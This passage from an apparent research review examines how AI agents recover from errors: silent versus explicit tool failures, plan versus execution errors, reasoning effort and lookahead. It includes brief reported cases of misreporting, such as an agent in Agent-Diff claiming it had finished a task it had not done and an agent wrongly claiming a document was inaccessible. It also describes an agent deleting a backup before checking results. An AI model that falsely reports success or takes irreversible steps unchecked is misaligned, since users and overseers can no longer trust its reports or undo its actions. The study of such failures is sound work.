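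Agents used the false value in a later tool call in 42.2% of cases after a silent failure, but never used the error message in a later call after an explicit failure. This difference exaggerates the effect of visibility, because an error message contains no value to reuse. It does show how silent failures spread, since a later call that contains a false value can look normal.

SecondChance reports similar results for errors that agents made themselves. Most were silent, and agents rarely corrected them without help. Turning on roaming for the wrong phone line can be a pure execution error, so an error can be hard to repair even when the plan is sound.

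An error can also be only partly visible to the agent. *ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) gives the agent a plan as a graph, which shows which tool calls depend on others and which can run at the same time. The plan or its results contain an error, and the agent has to write a diagnosis and a revised plan, which a judging model then scores. The paper tests 14 types of error, including wrong dependencies in the plan, wrong parameters, and tools that return nothing or time out.

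They report scores by error type for two models. These are averages for errors from the most recent round, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Type of error | GPT-4o mini, diagnosis | GPT-4o mini, new plan | DeepSeek-V4-flash, diagnosis | DeepSeek-V4-flash, new plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure of the plan | 37 | 26 | 73 | 54 |
| Tool parameters | 55 | 32 | 82 | 54 |
| Empty result or timeout | 45 | 23 | 72 | 54 |
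| Redundant tool call | 32 | 27 | 69 | 56 |

Both models were worse at diagnosing errors in the plan's structure than wrong parameters. They were worst at diagnosing redundant calls, which waste time but don't cause failures. Both results fit the explanation that less visible errors are harder to diagnose. But DeepSeek-V4-flash diagnosed planning errors about as well as empty results and timeouts, even though timeouts are obvious. A timeout shows that a call failed but not why, so the agent still has to work out the cause.

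The quality of DeepSeek-V4-flash's new plans hardly depended on the type of error. This is evidence that plan errors are not always harder to repair than execution errors, at least when a strong model is given the whole plan and prompted to reflect. An agent in the middle of a desktop task usually has neither the whole plan nor a prompt to reflect.

These scores reflect how well a model explains an error more than whether an agent would have noticed it, so they aren't recovery rates. Every model that Guan and colleagues tested went on to complete at least 88% of the tasks, so few of the errors would have stopped a model from completing its task. The judging model also matched the human annotators' scores only 81% of the time.

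Errors that had spread over several rounds were harder to diagnose, especially for the smaller model, GPT-4o mini. Its diagnosis scores fell for 13 of the 14 error types, by as much as 18%, while DeepSeek-V4-flash's fell by no more than 5%. On desktop tasks, both strong and weak agents recovered less often after a delay. A written plan may help because it keeps earlier steps visible.

### Finding a better plan

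Plan errors could be harder to repair than execution errors even if the agent noticed every one. An agent that clicks the wrong button can return to the plan it already had, but an agent whose plan has failed has to come up with a method it didn't think of the first time, which may require knowledge it lacks.

In *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026), nine models wrote short programs to complete 224 tasks in copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. In one task, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to add research files to a hub, a feature that Box opened to outside programs in July 2025, after most of the models had been trained. Without documentation, it tried the endpoint (the address for an operation) of an older feature called collections and got an empty response. It then listed the collections, found only "Favorites", and reported that it had finished the task. With documentation,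 it used the right endpoints and succeeded.

The empty response was a visible sign of trouble, but the agent didn't know about the method that would have worked. Choosing the wrong endpoint is a plan error in cases like this, because even a flawless call to it can't fill a hub. The models' errors on Box tasks seem to have depended heavily on such gaps in knowledge. Documentation raised scores by about 19 points on the hub tasks and about 3 points on the other Box tasks.

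Pysklo and colleagues also had a language model label the errors in about 4,000 runs. Agents recovered most often from execution errors, here meaning malformed output and code that wouldn't run. They recovered from 54.8% of these when they had documentation. Agents chose a wrong endpoint in roughly 400 runs, and none of those runs passed, with or without documentation.

The zero recovery rate for wrong endpoints is also suspicious because agents without documentation had to find endpoints by trial, and some of them probably tried a wrong address, got an error and then found the right one. The labelling model may have recorded a wrong endpoint mainly when the agent never moved on from it, which would make failure almost part of the definition. The categories also overlap, since one run can contain a wrong endpoint, a syntax error and other mistakes. The ranking is plausible, but the difference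 between 54.8% and zero is probably too large.

Scores varied with how agents responded to problems, in a pattern consistent with the need for a new plan. For eight of the nine models, runs in which the agent repeated a failed action unchanged scored 11 to 36 points lower than the model's other runs. Runs in which the agent looked up the correct value scored higher for all nine models, though the difference was negligible for one. Pysklo and colleagues treat these figures as associations because harder tasks may cause both repetition and low scores.

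PlanBench-XL shows how agents lose a good plan partway through. It counts a tool call as progress if the call produces new information that some route to the answer requires. In 72.4% of GPT-5.4's failures and 71.3% of Gemini-3.5-Flash's, the agent made some progress, then made an unhelpful call, and never made progress again. In 3.0% of failures, averaged over four models, the agent made progress again after an unhelpful call but still didn't reach the answer.

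The 3.0% covers only failed runs, so it isn't a recovery rate. It excludes runs in which the agent took a detour, came back and answered correctly. There were probably many such runs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 63% of the questions, although only about 66% of the kinds of information it obtained were relevant, so it must have taken detours in many of its successful runs.

Before 78% of their unhelpful calls, agents in the failed runs had already found a tool that would have advanced the task. They tended to use tools from their latest searches instead, while many of the useful ones had turned up earlier. After an agent went off course, a useful tool reappeared in its recent results in 42.5% of cases, but agents often still ignored it.

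Some agents evidently detected that they were stuck but didn't find another route. Leaving aside formatting failures, GPT-5.4 ended 77.3% of its failed runs by stating that it couldn't find or verify the answer, although it was told in its prompt that every task had a solution. In their failed runs, Gemini-3.5-Flash usually kept searching without finding an answer, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct usually gave a wrong one.

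When Liu and colleagues responded to each wrong final answer by telling the agent to continue exploring, up to five times, most models improved by less than five percentage points. This instruction was similar to the notice on desktop tasks, which also did little to help agents recover from planning errors.

The length of the remaining route mattered more. GPT-5.4 answered 51.9% of the questions when no tools were blocked, around 30% when one randomly chosen route was left, and 11.4% when only the longest route was left. A repair can therefore fail because the new plan is long, even if the agent detects that it needs one. Execution errors rarely pose this problem, because the old plan still works.

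Planning errors are harder to notice and require a new plan, and both probably contribute to the gap in recovery rates on desktop tasks. Agents recovered from none of their planning errors without help, and from about 15% when told the error's location and type. Finding the error was therefore part of the difficulty, but agents still failed to recover from most errors after being told about them, so much of the difficulty lay in repairing the error or completing the rest of the task.

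### Games where agents repaired most failed plans

The strongest evidence against a large gap comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of games played on colored grids. The games have no instructions, so players must discover the rules and the goal by trying things. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, recorded people thinking aloud as they played, and collected published runs by language models on the same 25 games. They then labelled the errors in the successful runs and whether the player later corrected them:

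| Type of error | Repaired by models | Repaired by people |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt that missed its goal | 728 of 822 (89%) | 916 of 1,002 (91%) |
| Input that differed from the intended one | 6 of 7 (86%) | 134 of 136 (99%) |
| False belief about a rule | 451 of 593 (76%) | 11 of 15 (73%) |

The researchers call the attempts in the first row planning failures. If those count as plan errors, models repaired plan errors about as often as execution errors, but seven execution errors are too few for a reliable comparison.

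All of these figures come from successful runs, 144 by people and 119 by models. This inflates the repair rates because a player usually has to repair an error to finish the game. Suppose an agent plays 100 games, makes one planning error in each that loses the game unless repaired, and repairs 20 of these errors. It wins those 20 games, so its repair rate is 100% among the wins but 20% across all games.

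The same effect appears in a weaker form when some errors aren't fatal. Let $r$ be the share of errors that the agent repairs, $v$ its chance of finishing after a repair, and $u$ its chance of finishing without one. If each run contains one error, the share of errors repaired among successful runs is

$$P(\text{repaired} \mid \text{success}) = \frac{rv}{rv + (1-r)u}$$

With $r = 0.2$, $v = 0.6$ and $u = 0.02$, this comes to 88%. These values are only illustrative, but they show that an agent that repairs one error in five could produce a figure like the one in the table. The models averaged about seven failed attempts per successful run, so the real calculation would be more complicated. Calculating the true rate requires the failed runs.

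The definition of a planning failure also favors cases that are easier to repair. It includes any attempt that misses a goal the player had stated, so the player can normally see that it has failed. In one game, a person planned to put an orange object in place and then move a yellow one. The next screen showed that the plan was wrong, because moving the yellow object had moved the orange one too. An agent that leaves a bank without reading the list of payments sees no comparable sign of its mistake.

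The game results therefore support the second prediction of the visibility explanation, that agents can repair plan errors when the failure is visible. False beliefs about the rules are less consistently visible, because a player can hold one for a long time without doing anything that exposes it. Models corrected 76% of these beliefs, compared with 89% of failed attempts. Both figures come from the same successful runs, so selection can't easily explain the whole difference, although some false beliefs may have survived because they didn't affect the game.

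Mistakes are also easier to repair in a game. A player can usually try again or restart the level, whereas an agent that has published a false list of subscriptions can't take it back. The gap between planning and control errors was also smaller on the Grand Theft Auto tasks that Chen and colleagues tested than on desktop tasks.

The desktop benchmark includes only tasks that an agent failed three times, so it leaves out the plan errors that the agent found and fixed in its successful runs. This lowers its recovery rate for plan errors, while the choice of successful runs raises the rate in the games. The rate in ordinary work probably lies between zero and 89%, and closer to zero when the flawed plan produces nothing that looks wrong.

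## How reasoning style affects recovery

Models that deliberate recover more often from mistakes in their own reasoning, on at least some kinds of problem. The evidence is less clear for errors in an environment. In the closest comparison, reasoning models did no better than instruct models from the same families. Other tests suggest that deliberation can help when tools change or when an agent takes over a failed run. Agents that work out the result of each move before choosing one also recover more often, but the main evidence comes from tasks where they can preview those results.

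### What reasoning style can mean

"Reasoning style" can refer to whether a model deliberates before it acts, how long it deliberates, or whether it looks several steps ahead. Suppose an agent has to book the cheapest nonstop flight and finds fares of $150 and $170 from two airlines. An agent that doesn't deliberate might click the lower fare. One that does might first check both flights against the request, using anywhere from fifty words to five thousand. If the airline with the $150 fare adds a compulsory $40 fee on the next page, an agent that looks ahead would anticipate the fee and choose the $170 fare.

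Deliberation and lookahead can vary separately. A model can deliberate for a long time without looking ahead, for instance by rereading the same page, and a search program can look ahead for a model that never deliberates.

Comparing models from different makers mixes all three with differences in size, training and skill at reading screens. Among the ten commercial models in *CLASHarness* (2026), a computer-use benchmark, those that used more reasoning tokens had lower pass rates, with a correlation of −0.70. This may reflect weaker models writing more because they were struggling, since raising the effort setting from low to high within each model improved five models, left four about the same and made only one worse. Similarly, the differences in recovery that Duan and colleagues found between Claude and Kimi models can't be attributed to reasoning style.

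Comparisons within one model are better, but changing a setting doesn't always change how much the model deliberates. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 a limit of 32,000 thinking tokens per request in some sessions and 4,000 in others. The model used a median of about 400 tokens per turn with either limit, so the researchers treated the two settings as samples of the same agent.

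### Matched pairs facing the same faults

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Obada Kraishan, October 2026) compares reasoning and instruct models within three families: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and the thinking and instruct versions of Qwen3. The agents worked on 24 tasks in simulated services, including a file system, a stock-trading account and a travel-booking system. They could make at most 15 tool calls per run.

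In most runs, a program between the agent and its tools injected one of four faults:

- Timeout: the call fails with a timeout error.
- Missing tool: the agent gets a message that the tool is unavailable.
- Renamed parameter: the tool rejects the call because it doesn't recognize an argument.
- Silent corruption: the tool returns a wrong value in the right format, such as a number changed by 20% to 60% or a list with an item missing.

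Kraishan also ran every task without a fault. Excluding runs in which the planned fault never occurred left 1,694 of the 1,920 runs. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error and 58.8% of runs with silent corruption. They also reported a problem after 26.8% of successful calls in the clean runs, so some apparent detections of corrupted values were probably false alarms.

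The table compares each reasoning model with its instruct counterpart on the same tasks and faults:

| Family | Noticed: reasoning / instruct | Changed next action: reasoning / instruct | Recovered: reasoning / instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 82.0% / 88.2% | 75.2% / 70.8% | 66.5% / 68.3% |
| DeepSeek | 78.6% / 82.5% | 74.6% / 65.9% | 38.9% / 42.1% |
| Qwen | 67.5% / 84.0% | 92.6% / 74.8% | 44.2% / 46.6% |

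Across 450 matched pairs of runs, the reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their counterparts and changed their next action 10.4 points more often. They recovered 2.4 points less often, which could be due to chance. Only the Qwen pair showed a clear difference in both noticing faults and changing the next action. The Claude models' difference in noticing was not statistically significant in a second analysis that used all of their fault runs, and the DeepSeek differences could also be due to chance.

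Kraishan suggests that deliberation helps a model more with thinking of another action than with checking a returned value. How the study measured noticing and replanning could also explain part of the pattern. A judging model used what the agent said after seeing the result to decide whether the agent had noticed a fault. A reasoning model that identified the problem in its deliberation but acted without mentioning it could therefore be counted as not noticing it.

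An agent counted as replanning if its next call used a different tool or different arguments. An agent that doesn't notice silent corruption will usually move on to the next step of the task, and this counts as replanning. Repeating the call may be the best response to a timeout, but it doesn't count. The reasoning models may therefore have changed their next action more often without being better at replanning.

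An agent counted as recovered if the environment ended in the same state as in a clean run by the same model. Language models vary from run to run, so even two clean runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Compared with that baseline, only the missing tool clearly reduced recovery, to 39.9%. After each of the other faults, agents matched the clean run's final state in 59% to 60% of runs.

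Most of the faults therefore did little measurable damage, so a better reasoner had little opportunity to show an advantage. DeepSeek-R1's runs matched its own clean runs 41.7% of the time without a fault and 38.9% with one. Silent corruption also changed only what the agent read. An agent could give the user a false account balance and still count as recovered if it left the account itself in the right state.

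The evidence that deliberation made no difference to recovery is fairly weak. The 95% confidence interval runs from 9.3 points worse for the reasoning models to 4.5 points better. The study covers only three pairs of models and 24 tasks, and none of the models is newer than 2025. DeepSeek-R1 had trouble with the interface, often writing tool calls as ordinary text, which the system didn't execute.

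The reasoning models also had a limit of only 2,048 thinking tokens. This may matter less than it seems, since Claude Opus 5 typically used about 400 tokens per turn even with a much higher limit. But an agent might need more than usual just after a fault, so testing several limits would be more informative.

### Recovery inside a chain of thought

Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues found a larger benefit from deliberation in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, published in August 2026. They studied answers to questions rather than actions in an environment. GPT-4o marked failures in 15,282 responses from 15 models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The failures included invalid inferences, factual errors and skipped steps. The recovery rate was the share of responses with at least one failure that still reached the right answer:

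$$\text{Recovery rate} = P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{at least one failure})$$

The results depended on the benchmark:

| Benchmark | Thinking models | Instruct models |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 40.8% | 17.8% |
| VisualPuzzles (visual reasoning) | 23.0% | 8.4% |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 16.8% | 6.3% |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 45.9% | 47.5% |
| MMMU (academic knowledge with images) | 32.9% | 33.8% |
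| LogiQA2 (logic) | 11.1% | 24.5% |

On the first three benchmarks, thinking models recovered two to three times as often as instruct models. On MMLU-Pro, they made more logical errors (in 51.1% of responses, against 41.4%) but reached the right answer after more of them. On MathVista and MMMU, the two groups recovered at about the same rate, and thinking models did better because fewer of their responses contained invalid logic (32% to 45%, compared with 53% to 55%).

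On LogiQA2, instruct models recovered more often than thinking models and scored higher overall. They also took shortcuts in more of their responses (34.2%, compared with 20.3%). This is a problem for the recovery measure, which counts shortcuts and lucky guesses as failures. A model that skips a step and still gets the right answer is counted as having recovered, even though it corrected nothing. GPT-4o also saw the correct answer while marking, which may have made it more likely to find failures in wrong responses.

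Self-correction is more direct evidence of repair. Nyandwi and colleagues found it in roughly 21% to 55% of thinking models' responses, depending on the benchmark, and in 3% to 15% of instruct models' responses. Among responses with a failure, those with self-correction were right 39 percentage points more often than those without.

That comparison could reflect differences in question difficulty, so the researchers also had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answer each of 250 mathematics problems eight times. With thinking, answers that included self-correction were correct 27 percentage points more often than other answers to the same problem. For the instruct version, the difference was 8 points. The association was weaker in larger models. In Qwen's vision models on MathVista, the difference fell from 30 points at 2 billion parameters to 6 points at 32 billion.

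A model can fix a mistake in its chain of thought much more easily than one it has made in an environment. Suppose it adds a $150 fare and a $40 fee and writes $180. Both numbers are still in its context, so it can add them again and use the correct total, $190. The wrong total stays in the text but does no further harm.

Suppose an agent has paid for the wrong flight. However long it deliberates, it may not find out until it opens the confirmation page. It then has to find the cancellation rules, possibly pay a fee, and book again before it runs out of steps. Deliberation could help it plan the recovery, but the agent still has to act to discover the error and undo its effects.

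Avoiding an error can also take less computation than repairing it. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) found that, on two mathematics benchmarks, reasoning longer at the start used computation more efficiently than checking or retrying answers later. This approach works when the problem statement contains everything the model needs. An agent often has to act to learn what a website offers or whether a tool works, so it can't prevent every error by thinking longer at the start.

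### Longer deliberation in the same model

*ScrambleToolBench* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that longer deliberation helps agents recover in an environment. Agents worked through sets of five tasks, either with stable tools or with tools that changed along the way. Raising Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning effort from low to high increased its average number of completed tasks from 3.40 to 5.00 with stable tools, and from 1.25 to 4.90 with changing ones. Claude Sonnet 5 also completed more tasks at higher effort. Each condition had only 20 sets of tasks, so the exact averages are uncertain, but Gemini's gain with changing tools is too large to dismiss.

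The paper attributes the gain to fewer failed searches and reports no evidence that either model had discovered the more efficient way to recover. A model can evidently complete more tasks after a change by searching more persistently, without diagnosing what changed.

More deliberation can also use up the steps an agent needs to act. In *CLASHarness*, Gemini 3.5 Flash was the only model that got worse at high effort, and its pass rate fell from 13.5% to 3.0%. Reasoning loops consumed its steps, and it reached the 20-step limit in 91.9% of its failed rounds. An agent in this state could recognize its mistake but have no steps left to fix it.

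Average scores can hide failures on individual tasks. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) tested eight models on four benchmarks and found that higher effort often raised a model's overall success but made it fail some tasks it had solved at lower effort.

The effect may also depend on whether the difficulty lies in planning or execution. In *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 controlled simulated bodies with and without thinking. Thinking improved their results on perception and planning tasks but lowered their success on tasks that needed precise actions, such as alignment and navigation. These are success rates rather than recovery rates, but they suggest that thinking could help an agent find a better plan without helping it correct an imprecise movement.

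Models also differ in how they recover, regardless of how long they deliberate. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026) tested agents that run scientific experiments. At maximum effort, Claude Opus recovered by choosing which existing data to trust and reporting its uncertainty. GPT Astra, at its default effort, designed new experiments whose results its simulator could explain. Giving Opus more time to think did not make it adopt Astra's approach.

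### Recovery by model and error type in a video game

Chen and colleagues measured how often six recent models recovered from each type of error in Grand Theft Auto tasks. For each model, they took one run of each of 150 tasks and found the first error that affected the task. They counted the agent as having recovered if, within its next ten decisions, it completed the task or made progress on two consecutive moves. Unclear cases counted as failures to recover.

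Chen and colleagues published percentages, which together with their totals are enough to reconstruct the counts. Calibration and regulation errors are both errors of control:

| Model | Perception | Planning | Calibration | Regulation | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 1 of 5 | 2 of 2 | 18 of 26 | 23 of 34 | 44 of 67 (66%) |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0 of 8 | 2 of 5 | 15 of 28 | 18 of 30 | 35 of 71 (49%) |
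| Qwen3.8-27B | 8 of 30 | 11 of 38 | 6 of 25 | 6 of 28 | 31 of 121 (26%) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 7 of 24 | 3 of 14 | 7 of 27 | 6 of 31 | 23 of 96 (24%) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 4 of 20 | 5 of 19 | 5 of 22 | 8 of 38 | 22 of 99 (22%) |
| Kimi-K3 | 2 of 25 | 6 of 18 | 6 of 29 | 10 of 39 | 24 of 111 (22%) |

The published recovery rates on planning errors are 100% for GPT-6-Astra and 40% for GPT-6.1-Sol, but the first is based on only two errors and the second on five. These samples are too small to show whether either model is particularly good at repairing its plans.

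Combining cells gives more reliable recovery rates. The two GPT models recovered from 74 of their 118 calibration and regulation errors (63%), while the other four models recovered from 54 of 239 (23%). The GPT models' advantage therefore came mostly from correcting these control errors. They recovered from only 1 of 13 perception errors, so they were apparently no better than the others at detecting that they had misread the scene.

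The other four models recovered from 25 of 89 planning errors (28%), slightly above their rate for control errors. This differs from the large gap on desktop tasks. The planning errors here included getting out of a car the task required, which an agent can fix by getting back in.

Longer outputs weren't associated with better recovery. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, run at maximum effort, generated about 26 times as many output tokens as GPT-6-Astra, run at high effort, but recovered a third as often. The models come from different developers, so this doesn't show that the extra tokens hurt recovery. In a rough comparison within DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi, maximum effort wasn't consistently more accurate than high effort.

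The game normally paused while a model deliberated, so thinking for longer used up no game time. In a separate test on the 103 three-dimensional tasks, the game kept running during deliberation. GPT-6.1-Sol's accuracy fell from 62.1% to 39.8%, and it failed every task that involved following, intercepting or evading someone. If a car drifts off the road, it keeps moving while the agent works out how to steer back, so the best correction may no longer work a few seconds later.

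### Looking ahead before choosing

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, kept the model the same and changed how it chose its moves. The agent had to answer questions by moving through a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts. To find out where a film's director was born, for example, it would follow one link from the film to the director and another from the director to the birthplace. Every graph contained at least one route to the answer.

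They compared four methods, using Llama 3.1 8B by default:

- Single step: the agent takes the link with the best immediate score.
- Beam search: it keeps the eight partial routes with the highest total scores so far.
- Lookahead: it simulates two steps along each option before choosing.
- FLARE: it simulates routes up to three steps ahead, scores each route as a whole and uses those scores to revise its estimate of the first move. It then makes one move and plans again.

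If $\hat{r}$ is the immediate score and $s_t$ the current position, the single-step agent chooses

$$a_t = \arg\max_a \hat{r}(s_t, a, s_{t+1})$$

while the lookahead agent also counts the best immediate score among the moves $b$ that it could make from the next position:

$$a_t = \arg\max_a \left[\hat{r}(s_t, a, s_{t+1}) + \max_b \hat{r}(s_{t+1}, b, s_{t+2})\right]$$

The researchers also marked some first moves as traps, which scored well immediately but made the answer unreachable or much further away. They counted the first departure from every shortest or otherwise optimal route as an error, and a correct final answer after that as a recovery:

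| Method | Recovered after first error | Chose a trap first | Average step of first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 5.4% | 55.6% | 1.6 |
| Beam search | 11.4% | 71.9% | 2.0 |
| Lookahead | 22.4% | 23.6% | 2.8 |
| FLARE | 29.7% | 17.8% | 3.2 |

The order was the same on all three sets of questions. Looking ahead delayed the first error and made recovery more likely. Beam search chose traps more often than the single-step agent did, so considering more routes isn't enough if the agent still ranks them by their scores so far.

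However, the agents made different errors, so their recovery rates aren't directly comparable. When the researchers forced every agent to start with a trap, all of them failed. When they forced a correct first move, the methods performed about equally well. Lookahead agents chose fewer traps, so part of their advantage in recovery probably comes from making less serious errors. This can't be the full explanation, because beam search chose the most traps and still recovered twice as often as the single-step method.

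Lookahead was also unusually easy in this setting because the agent could see where each link led. An agent on an airline's website can't preview the result of paying for a ticket. It has to predict the next page, and a wrong prediction could lead it to reject a good move or make a bad one with more confidence.

Even accurate lookahead can fail if the important consequence is too far away. Wang and colleagues prove that for an agent that looks $k$ steps ahead in a task of $H$ steps, there are tasks in which it falls short of the best possible score by at least

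$$R_{\max} \left\lfloor \frac{H-1}{k+1} \right\rfloor$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for one step. In a 13-step task, an agent that looks two steps ahead could miss four such rewards. This is a worst case, built by placing each reward just beyond what the agent can see.

The experiments don't test whether reasoning models can plan, although the paper's title suggests that they can't. The paper uses "reasoning" to mean choosing each move by its immediate score, and the four models in its main comparison, all Llama 3.1 or GPT-4o models, don't deliberate at length. A reasoning model may consider several future moves before choosing one.

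One result on ALFWorld suggests training can provide some of the same benefit as a separate search. A ReAct agent completed 61.3% of the household tasks, and adding FLARE raised this to 77.8%. An agent trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting completed 77.4% without a separate search. The agents differed in training, so their similar scores don't prove they planned the same way.

### Taking over a failed run

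An agent that does well on fresh tasks may do less well when it takes over another agent's failed attempt. Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-4o mini first attempted tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of difficult command-line tasks for agents. Five other models then took over the failed runs. The new agent might inherit a broken function or a badly applied change to a file.

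On average, the models completed 26.3% of the original tasks from a clean start, but only 11.2% when they took over a failed run. Their ranking also changed. Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from first place, with 34.8% from a clean start, to third at recovery, while GPT-5 came first at recovery despite completing only 20.2% from a clean start. The reasoning model o4-mini scored lowest from a clean start but did significantly better at recovery than the instruct model GPT-4.1.

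The last comparison is the most relevant to reasoning style, because both models come from OpenAI. It suggests that deliberation may help more after a failure than at the start of a task. But the two models differ in more than deliberation, and one pair is too few to establish a general rule. The recovery test also includes only tasks that GPT-4o mini had failed. These tasks may be harder, which could explain the fall in scores and perhaps some of the change in ranking.

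Letta also varied what the new agent knew about the failed attempt. Agents did worse than on clean tasks when they received only the altered files and settings, worse again with a summary of the earlier actions, and worst with the full history. The history seems to have misled agents more often than it helped them find the cause of the failure, much as earlier errors led models to make new ones when they kept a running total.

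Qwen's thinking models resisted that effect in the running-total task, so reasoning models might also be less easily misled by a failed history. This could explain why GPT-5 and o4-mini rose in the ranking. To test this explanation, researchers would need to compare how much each model's score falls when it is given the history.

### When deliberation replaces feedback

Deliberation can make recovery harder if an agent relies on what it expects to happen and stops looking at what did happen. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, studied this in 3,908 runs by 19 models on SWE-bench Verified. They describe three patterns:

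- Analysis paralysis: the agent keeps writing plans but hardly acts on them.
- Rogue actions: after an error, it issues several dependent actions at once without waiting for the results.
- Premature disengagement: it stops because it predicts success or failure, without checking.

Each pattern can prevent recovery. Suppose a coding agent edits a file, runs a program and deletes a backup in a single response. If the edit failed, the agent doesn't see the error message until after it has deleted the backup.

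Cuadron and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score each of the agents' bug-fixing runs for overthinking, from 0 to 10. Reasoning models averaged 3.5 and other models 2.2, and models with higher scores fixed fewer bugs. The study did not measure recovery. Failure may also cause some of the overthinking, since an agent stuck on a hard bug may keep planning because nothing has worked.

Their results also suggest that overthinking is not the same as long deliberation. OpenAI's o1 had a slightly lower average overthinking score at high effort than at low effort (2.4 against 2.8) and fixed more bugs (29.1% against 21.0%). DeepSeek-R1 had about the same overthinking score as DeepSeek-V3.

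The interface mattered more. When o1 could call tools through its built-in function-calling format instead of writing commands as text, its overthinking score fell from 2.4 to 1.1 and its success rate rose from 29.1% to 47.7%. Some of the harm that seemed to come from o1's reasoning style probably came from difficulty with the text format. The same may be true of DeepSeek-R1's results in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, where it wrote some of its tool calls as text.

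These models are old, and newer ones have had much more training in using tools, but similar failures still appeared in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), which compared small agents with thinking on and off. In one case, the agent with thinking attempted a calculation without running code and gave a wrong answer, while the agent without thinking correctly ran code. In another, the agent reasoned that an online document was inaccessible and gave up without searching for it, so it never found out that the document was accessible.

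## Whether stronger reasoning models trade repair for shorter paths

In most comparisons, stronger models repair a larger share of their errors than weaker models do. But in a test of phone agents, the model that completed the most tasks had the lowest recovery rate. Stronger models generally make fewer errors, so they may succeed through short, clean runs while being no better at repair than weaker models, or even worse. However, models that are equally good at repair can also have different recovery rates if they make a different mix of errors, and no study has yet isolated a trade-off between repair ability and shorter paths.

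### What a trade would mean

The hypothesis is that, on the same tasks, a stronger reasoning model takes fewer actions, makes fewer errors, and repairs a smaller share of the errors it makes. Only the last part is surprising. In the flight example, a weaker agent might click several wrong fields and fix each one, while a stronger agent might click the right fields but choose the wrong Friday and continue to the payment page without correcting it.

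A stronger model could have a lower recovery rate than a weaker one for at least three reasons. It may have become worse at repairing errors, perhaps because few of its training runs went wrong. It may be able to repair an error but tend to stop or start again instead. Or it may be just as good at repair as the weaker model but make errors that are harder to fix. A developer would want to retrain a model that had become worse at repair, but might change nothing if the rate is low only because the model no longer makes easy errors.

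### How equal skill can give unequal rates

Suppose two models each repair 80% of their execution errors and 10% of their plan errors, and no task contains more than one error. Over 100 tasks, the weaker model makes 80 execution errors and 20 plan errors, and the stronger model makes 8 and 10. On average, they repair the following numbers:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Execution errors repaired | 64 of 80 | 6.4 of 8 |
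| Plan errors repaired | 2 of 20 | 1 of 10 |
| All errors repaired | 66 of 100 (66%) | 7.4 of 18 (41%) |
| Errors left unrepaired | 34 | 10.6 |

The stronger model's recovery rate is 25 percentage points lower than the weaker model's, although the two are equally skilled at repairing errors. If a task fails exactly when it contains an unrepaired error, the stronger model completes 89% of the tasks and the weaker one 66%.

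The overall rate $r$ is an average of the rates for execution errors, $r_e$, and plan errors, $r_p$, weighted by the share $w$ of errors that are execution errors:

$$r = w\,r_e + (1-w)\,r_p$$

Here $w$ is 80% for the weaker model and 44% for the stronger one. The stronger model avoids 90% of the weaker model's execution errors but only half of its plan errors.

The stronger model could even be better at repairing both kinds of error and still have the lower overall rate. If it repaired 90% of its execution errors and 25% of its plan errors, it would repair 9.7 of its 18 errors, or 54%. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Comparing the models separately on each type of error, or giving both models the same mix, avoids it. With equal numbers of plan and execution errors, the models in the table would each repair 45%.

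Errors of the same type can also differ in difficulty. Hu and colleagues warn that GPT 5.5's few remaining failures on desktop tasks were harder than Claude Opus 4.8's. Still, across their six agents, those that succeeded more often from a clean start also tended to recover more often (rank correlation 0.89).

### Phone agents that deviate less and recover less

*How GUI Agents Fail* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of the hypothesized pattern. The study tested eleven models on 169 tasks in ten apps on real Android phones. Each model did every task twice, once with a short statement of the goal and once with detailed instructions for one working route, and could take at most 15 actions per attempt.

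The researchers mapped each app as a graph of screens and the actions that connect them. An agent deviates when it leaves the part of the graph that is relevant to the task, and it recovers when it returns. These are the results for seven of the models with detailed instructions:

| Model | Tasks completed | Steps that deviated | Deviations recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.9% | 12.2% | 56.5% |
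| GLM-5.3-Flash | 59.8% | 7.4% | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.1% | 18.6% | 59.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 51.5% | 13.5% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33.7% | 19.3% | 81.1% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 16.6% | 33.1% | 82.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 10.1% | 51.5% | 78.9% |

Across all eleven models, the rank correlation between success and recovery is −0.63 with detailed instructions and −0.17 with short ones. The weaker correlation could easily be chance in a sample this small.

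However, returning to the route is a weak form of recovery. UI-TARS recovered from 79% of its deviations but completed only 10% of the tasks. An agent that opens the wrong menu, goes back and opens it again gets credit for each return, so weak agents can accumulate many easy recoveries in a single failed run. Across all runs, success and recovery still went together. On a score that combines how often and how fast agents recovered, successful runs with detailed instructions averaged 0.73 and failed runs 0.57.

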